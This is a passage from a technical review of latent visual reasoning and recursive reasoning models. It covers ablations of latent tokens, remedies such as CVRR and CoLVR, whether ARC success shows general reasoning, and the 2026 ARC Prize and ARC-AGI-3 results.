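Covering the image is artificial, so they also built a set of puzzles closer to an abstract reasoning test. Each puzzle shows a Tetris-like shape, a rotated copy of it and a different shape. The solver has to choose, from four options, the picture that shows the different shape rotated in the same way. There are 4,000 training puzzles and 400 test puzzles.

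| Source of the latent tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Computed from the correct helper image | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| Computed from a random helper image | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Placeholders in training and testing | 34% |

LanteRn clearly uses the correct vectors when given them, but it can't produce them, and with its own vectors it does no better than the model that had only placeholders. The 86% doesn't show much reasoning either. In the dataset's sample puzzle, the question states the rotation in words, and the helper image's label suggests that the image shows the new shape already rotated. If so, the correct vectors contain the answer, and the model only has to match them to one of the four options.

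The models also produce nearly the same vectors for every question. In VisCoT, the average similarity between a model's vectors for different questions was between 0.82 and 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Viveiros and colleagues ranked the correct vectors for 300 questions by their similarity to those a model produced. The right match was among the top ten at most 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. On the rotation puzzles, LanteRn did no better than chance.

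Errors that accumulate from one vector to the next explain part of this. When LVR received correct vectors for its first few steps, the vectors it generated next were closer to their targets, but this similarity tended to decline again as it generated more.

### Making the latent step necessary

Two papers from September 2026 propose remedies. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, cut off the other routes from the image to the answer. Their system, CVRR, processes the image and the question together through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-VL. By then, the hidden states at the question's positions contain most of the visual information the model needs. CVRR takes these as its starting state $h_1$ and keeps the states at the image's positions, $v$, fixed. It then applies one layer repeatedly:

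$$h_t = (1-\beta)\,h_{t-1} + \beta\, f_\phi(h_{t-1}, v), \qquad t = 2, \dots, T$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much of the state changes at each step, and $T$ is normally 4. Before the answer begins, CVRR discards $v$ and everything else computed from the image except $h_T$. CVRR is closer to TRM than to LVR because it repeatedly updates one state while the input stays available.

CVRR's answers depend on the latent state. Its accuracy on V\* fell from 81.2% to 14.0% when Park and colleagues replaced the state with one from an example with a different answer. It fell to about 36% when they used noise or a state from a blank image. The design guarantees some drop, because the latent state is the answer's only source of visual information. A test with a version retrained without access to $v$ during the updates is more informative. That version lost 12 points on V\*. On MMVP, which asks the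 same question about pairs of similar images, it got both answers right 18.0% of the time instead of 52.7%. The repeated updates therefore extract useful information from the image.

Park and colleagues retrained six older models, including LVR and Monet, with the same bottleneck, and none scored above 39.8% on V\*. They attribute this to the starting state, since CVRR itself scored only 37.2% when it started from a version of the question processed without the image. But making the latent step necessary barely improved CVRR's accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which reached 80.6% on V\* and 52.0% on MMVP pairs.

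Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, left the image available and tried to make the latent tokens respond to it. They first edited photographs, for instance changing the colour of a mug or removing a ball. The edits changed the correct answer in 81% to 86% of cases, but LVR changed its answer in only 6% to 13%, and its latent vectors barely changed.

Their method, ReaLVR, adds a target to the reinforcement-learning stage, when the model is producing its own latent vectors. For each vector $z_t$, it compares the similarity to the relevant part of the image, $p^+$, with the similarity to the closest of several unrelated images, $p^-$:

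$$g_t = \mathrm{sim}(z_t, p^+) - \max_{p^-} \mathrm{sim}(z_t, p^-), \qquad \ell = \sum_t w_t \max(m - g_t,\, 0)$$

Training pushes $g_t$ up to a margin $m$. The weight $w_t$ is larger for tokens that receive more attention from the correct answer than from the model's own wrong answers.

ReaLVR averaged 63.7% on five image benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for LVR after reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues also applied ReaLVR to a model with 235 billion parameters, which then scored 1 to 2 points higher than the unmodified model on three benchmarks. Replacing the eight tokens that received the most attention lowered ReaLVR's probability of the correct answer by 11 points, from 0.70 to 0.59, compared with 4 points for LVR. ReaLVR's answers depend more on these tokens than LVR's do, but most of the probability remains when the tokens are replaced.

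### Results on abstract puzzles

There appear to be no published results for latent visual tokens on ARC, Raven-style matrices or Bongard problems (which ask for the concept that separates two groups of pictures). Beger and colleagues cite several studies in which multimodal models' failures on Bongard problems and Raven-style matrices seemed to come more from vision than from reasoning. If so, better visual tokens could help.

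The closest evidence comes from smaller puzzle tests. Several of them involve CoLVR, which Ding, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CoLVR*, designed to keep latent vectors from becoming too similar. After a short phase of direct matching, CoLVR no longer has to reproduce a target exactly. Each hidden state $h_i$ only has to be closer to the features of an image with a hint drawn on it, $S^+$, than to altered versions of those features, $S^-_j$:

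$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i, S^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i, S^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i, S^-_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of latent tokens and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates the alternatives. A reinforcement-learning stage then rewards latent vectors that are more similar to those from a correct attempt than to those from incorrect ones.

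| Test | Latent models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| BLINK IQ-Test, run by Li and colleagues | LVR 27.3–29.3% | Base model 26.0%, fine-tuned 26.7% |
| BLINK IQ-Test, run by Park and colleagues | LVR 28.0%, Monet 17.3%, CVRR 28.0% | Base model 30.0%, fine-tuned 24.0% |
| VisPuzzle | CoLVR 37.00%, LVR 37.00%, Mirage 36.75% | None reported |
| Mazes harder than in training | CoLVR 36%, Mirage 32% | Fine-tuned 29% |
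| Jigsaw puzzles like those in training | CoLVR 78.0%, Mirage 70.0% | Fine-tuned 67.3% |

On the geometric puzzles in BLINK's IQ-Test section, LVR scores only 1 to 3 points above its base model. That would be two to five questions if the set has 150, as the percentages suggest. Park and colleagues tested seven existing latent models on the same puzzles, and all scored below the base model. The base model scored 26% in one evaluation and 30% in the other, so differences in testing procedure change the score more than LVR does.

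Monet's results on another benchmark, VisualPuzzles, are also hard to attribute to its latent tokens. Wang and colleagues report that Monet generalises strongly to abstract visual reasoning. But before reinforcement learning, it scored 30.5% on VisualPuzzles, while a version without one of its main safeguards scored 33.7%. That safeguard makes training corrections pass only through the latent tokens. It didn't help on these puzzles, although removing it lowered accuracy on V\*, which uses photographs, from 82.2% to 46.1%.

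CoLVR's improvements on out-of-domain tests are mostly on ordinary images too. After training on jigsaw puzzles, it beat Mirage by 4.7 points on V\* and 6.2 points on MMStar, a general test of image understanding. It beat LVR by 0.5 and 3.4 points. On VisPuzzle, the only puzzle set in that comparison, it tied with LVR and led Mirage by a quarter of a point. LVR was trained on different data, so comparing it with CoLVR doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

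The mazes provide slightly better evidence of transfer. After training on levels 3 to 6, CoLVR solved 36% of mazes at levels 7 and 8, compared with 32% for Mirage and 29% for ordinary fine-tuning. If each level had 100 mazes, as the whole-number scores suggest, CoLVR solved eight more than Mirage out of 200, which could be chance. Its accuracy was also less than half the 80.7% it reached on the levels it had trained on.

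Ding and colleagues also added noise to the latent vectors while the models solved mazes. CoLVR's accuracy held steady, while Mirage's dropped sharply. They interpret this as a sign that CoLVR can reason across a wider range of latent states, but a model whose answers didn't depend on its latent tokens would be just as stable. Giving CoLVR the latent vectors from a different maze would help distinguish the two explanations.

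## Does success on new puzzles show general reasoning?

Latent visual tokens have added little on abstract puzzles so far, so the case for general reasoning in latent-reasoning models depends mainly on the ARC scores of small recursive models. To get from those scores to general reasoning, one also has to assume something about what ARC tasks demand and how far the models' ability extends. The argument has four steps:

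1. Every ARC task has its own rule, so a solver has to infer the rule afresh from the demonstrations.
2. Recursive models solve many tasks whose query outputs they never saw.
3. They must therefore have inferred rules that were new to them.
4. A system that can infer new rules reasons in a general way.

ARC's designers, Chollet and colleagues, write that every task follows a different logic and that nobody should be able to prepare for a task.

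Wang and colleagues, who developed HRM, lean towards the conclusion that success on new puzzles shows general reasoning when they describe HRM's slow network as handling planning. Jolicoeur-Martineau, who considers HRM promising but not yet well understood, makes a weaker claim for TRM, that it generalises significantly better than HRM.

Chollet and colleagues gave TRM their top paper award for 2025 but wrote in January 2026 that nobody had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). By their criterion, AGI is achieved when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

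### New rules from familiar concepts

A new ARC rule may combine familiar concepts. Vakde, whose ordinary transformer matches TRM on ARC-AGI-1, writes that every concept needed for the evaluation tasks is present in the training tasks. ARC Prize designed the public training tasks to cover all the basic knowledge of objects, numbers and shapes that a solver needs. A model could therefore learn the concepts in training and then only have to recognise which ones a new task uses.

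But a rule can be new even when the concepts in it are familiar. If ARC drew on 50 concepts and each task combined three of them, there would be 19,600 combinations, and 1,000 training tasks would cover at most about 5% of them. People also build new rules from ideas they already have. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how good the evidence is that recursive models can't combine the concepts they have learned.

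Results on ARC-AGI-2, which has more complex tasks than ARC-AGI-1, provide some of that evidence. The new model in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* solved 59.5% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 11.7% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and URM dropped from 53.3% to 7.5%. The drops may be partly because the tasks are harder for everyone. Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 task and at least two solved it, so a task could be included even if most people who tried it failed.

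Chollet and colleagues use the term "knowledge overfitting" for cases where exposure to public tasks raises a language model's score on similar hidden tasks. CHARM, the recursive system with compact task embeddings, seems to benefit from its synthetic data in a similar way. What it learns from that data may carry over only to tasks written in the same style.

### Learning a rule by training on it

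HRM and TRM train on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations before they answer the queries. Each task has about three demonstrations, and none of them states the rule, so training has to find an operation that fits them and also works on the query. Most people would say that a person who studied three examples for an hour and then solved a fourth had learned something.

This reply argues convincingly that the models learn, but it implies that gradient descent does the learning. The recursive updates only have to apply a rule that training has already fitted, so HRM's and TRM's scores are poor evidence that latent reasoning can infer a rule. Vakde's transformer supports this interpretation, since it learns from demonstrations in the same way and does about as well without recursion.

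BDH-CQ solves 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with fixed weights, which is better evidence of general reasoning. However, its rules often fail on larger or deeper problems.

Joint training on all the evaluation tasks isn't essential either, since TRM still solved 37.5% in the Liège experiments, which introduced those tasks one at a time after pretraining.

Another objection, raised by Melanie Mitchell and the other developers of ConceptARC, is that a right answer to one query is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. This applies to nearly every ARC-AGI-1 score of a recursive model, and the results on ConceptARC-100 support it. A more informative test would run the full TRM or CHARM pipeline, with augmentation and voting, on many queries per task, but nobody has yet published one.

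### A skill with coloured grids

Even a model that infers rules well might be able to do so only for coloured grids. HRM and TRM also solve Sudokus and mazes, so their training methods are fairly general, but their developers train a separate model to solve each kind of puzzle.

Psychologists can draw conclusions about people's wider abilities from their scores on matrix puzzles because people who do well on these puzzles also tend to do well on many other tests. No comparable evidence exists for recursive models.

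A program with no neural network outscored TRM on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, which shows why the missing evidence matters. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents the program, AlexNot, which searches for short programs that reproduce a task's grids, using built-in pattern detectors. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks (13.33%) with 30 seconds of processor time per task. TRM's published score on the same set is 7.8%, or about nine tasks.

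The difference could be due to chance, but anyone who treats TRM's ARC score as proof of general reasoning should treat AlexNot's the same way. Case and Danger accept a version of this conclusion, crediting symbolic reasoning with "non-trivial fluid intelligence". They also adapted AlexNot to recover differential equations from noisy data. Both methods transfer to other problems, but each system built with them handles only the kind its developers prepared it for.

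### The case for memorised regularities

The opposite argument, that these models must have memorised regularities instead of learning rules, also has gaps. Its premises are that the models score well because their training data resembles the test, and that they fail when a task departs from that data.

The query outputs weren't in the training data, so the models can't have memorised them, and fitting a task's rule into the weights is a form of learning. The claim that the models memorise must therefore be about looser regularities, such as a tendency for outputs to be symmetrical or to keep most of the input's cells.

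A solver that has learned only loose regularities will rarely produce a perfect grid. In task 0520fde7, the two-panel puzzle, a solver that had learned only that the answer is a three-by-three grid of black and red cells would have 512 possible grids to choose from. Two random guesses would succeed about 0.4% of the time, and most ARC outputs have more cells. Neri and colleagues' briefly trained TRM, which got most tokens right but solved no queries, fits this pattern.

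CompressARC is another counterexample. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks without training on any other tasks, so it can't have memorised regularities from them, although its designers built in some knowledge of what ARC puzzles are like. CHARM also counts against the argument, because it solves some unseen tasks with a frozen network.

Failures on larger problems don't prove memorisation. A person who can multiply two-digit numbers in their head will usually fail with six-digit numbers, despite knowing the rule. Some recursive models fail similarly because their hidden states deteriorate over long calculations.

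A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. The rules these models learn often work only for the sizes, colours or layouts they have seen, as in BDH-CQ's case. On this view, the learned rules are narrow but still apply to new grids.

Journalists and researchers make similar arguments about language models. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes ARC-AGI-1 as a test that newer methods overpowered. But optimisation can involve learning, since gradient descent is itself optimisation. The important question is whether the result works on tasks unlike those used to produce it. Chollet and colleagues say that reasoning language models have some fluid intelligence, meaning they can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know, but that this ability remains tied to the models' knowledge in a way that human reasoning isn't.

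### The 2026 ARC Prize results

In the same January report, Chollet and colleagues judged that high accuracy on the static ARC puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but that solving them efficiently still required new science. The competition results eleven months later support the first claim.

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4, 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, ahead of Tufa Labs. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, and the winning solutions are open source.

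*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. Several copies of a language model attempt a task independently. Each writes and tests a program that turns inputs into outputs, and another agent inspects the solutions and revises the proposed grids. The language model has 176 billion parameters, and Frieder compressed it to fit on four L4 GPUs. The system scored 87.22% on the leaderboard that ran during the competition, which uses the semi-private tasks.

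On task 0520fde7, such an agent might first write a program that marks every cell filled in either panel. Running it on pair 1 would give six red cells instead of one, so the agent would know to try another rule. TRM can't check its answers this way. People can also read the rule in a written program and try it on larger grids. The rule can still be wrong, since a program that reproduces three demonstrations may fail on a fourth.

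Latent recursion was used in the 2025 winner, NVARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe as combining TRM-based components with a model trained at test time. Frieder's summary doesn't mention latent recursion, and Faisal doesn't mention it in connection with any winner. The table compares ARC-AGI-2 scores for systems that work in different ways. The scores come from different sets of tasks, which ARC Prize matched for difficulty.

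| System | How it finds the answer | Set | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frieder's agents | A language model writes and tests programs | Semi-private | 87.22% |
| CHARM | Recursive network, trained on the demonstrations and synthetic data | Public | 46.7% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Symbolic search combined with neural networks | Competition leaderboard | 31.53% |
| NVARC | Test-time training with TRM-based components | Private | 24.03% |
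| AlexNot | Symbolic search | Public | 13.33% |
| Model from *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* | Recursive network, trained on the demonstrations | Public | 11.7% |
| TRM | Recursive network, trained on the demonstrations | Public | 7.8% |

Faisal also reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the competition leaderboard, far above TRM's score. This shows that small models can still improve a great deal, whether or not this one is recursive.

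### Puzzles without demonstrations

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces solved examples with small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed actions, but is not told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the earlier versions as tests of modelling, in which a solver infers rules from example pairs. The games also require the agent to explore, set its own goals and plan.

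The official score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number people need when they first play it. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

Frontier models have improved very quickly on this test, but their scores depend heavily on the software around them. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A second setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The tester can't see that reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily take place in hidden states.

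| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The March and July scores come from Zeng and colleagues' account of ARC Prize's official tests, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them.

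Other teams have had similar success by changing only the software around a model. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by letting it keep its reasoning and compress long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) used its own agent system to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) explains how one such system works. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 85.1% on the 25 public games by having it write a working model of each game as a program:

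$$z = \mathrm{encode}(\text{grid}), \qquad z' = \mathrm{predict}(z, a)$$

Here $z$ contains the few facts that matter in the game, such as where the player is, and $z'$ is the state the program predicts after action $a$. If the prediction is wrong, the agent rewrites the program. Once the predictions are reliable, the agent can search for a winning sequence of actions without using any moves. The developers call $z$ a latent, but it consists of program variables that a person can read, unlike the hidden state of TRM.

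Scores on the public games call for some caution. Developers can study these games in advance, and Zeng and colleagues reached 99% partly by rerunning low-scoring games with another model and keeping the better result. But results on the hidden games are similar. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. ARC Prize describes an earlier entry from the team that used a small language model to write and run Python code as it played.

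Recursive models have hardly featured in this work. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists 14 entries for ARC-AGI-3, and none of their descriptions mentions a recursive model. The leaderboard lists HRM and TRM only for ARC-AGI-2, and a later variant of TRM only for ARC-AGI-1.

TRM couldn't play these games in its present form, because it needs demonstration pairs to train an embedding for each task. But each move provides a before-and-after pair of grids, so a similar network could train on those pairs to predict what actions do. It would need another component to explore and choose goals, and the scoring would penalise every extra move made to collect examples.

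### What success by different methods says about ARC

Program-writing agents, recursive networks and symbolic search all get ARC answers by finding something that fits the demonstrations and applying it to the query, but they do so in different ways. This isn't a flaw in the test, just as an arithmetic test needn't distinguish between a person and a calculator. But we can't tell from an ARC score how a system found its answers, or whether the same method would work elsewhere.

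ARC Prize doesn't treat a high score as proof of general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the series as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, with new versions expected as AI improves. On this view, failure on tasks most people find easy shows that a system lacks something, but success is weaker evidence because the system may still fail the next kind of task. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

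One could object that a test that changes whenever AI passes it can never show that AI reasons generally. ARC Prize can reply that Chollet set a stopping point in 2024: AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. But that criterion depends partly on how inventive the test designers are, and it applies to AI as a whole, so it can't establish how general a particular model such as TRM is.

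A score also doesn't measure how much a system had to learn beforehand, which is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. The language models behind the best ARC-AGI-2 entries have trained on vast amounts of text and code, possibly including public ARC tasks. TRM starts from random weights and learns from about 1,000 tasks, so its much lower score doesn't show that it learns less efficiently from its data. Vakde considers ARC unsolved as a test of data efficiency, excluding language models and systems that use large amounts of synthetic data. Reaching 85% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks after training only on the original public tasks would be much stronger evidence of a general ability to learn rules than any result so far.
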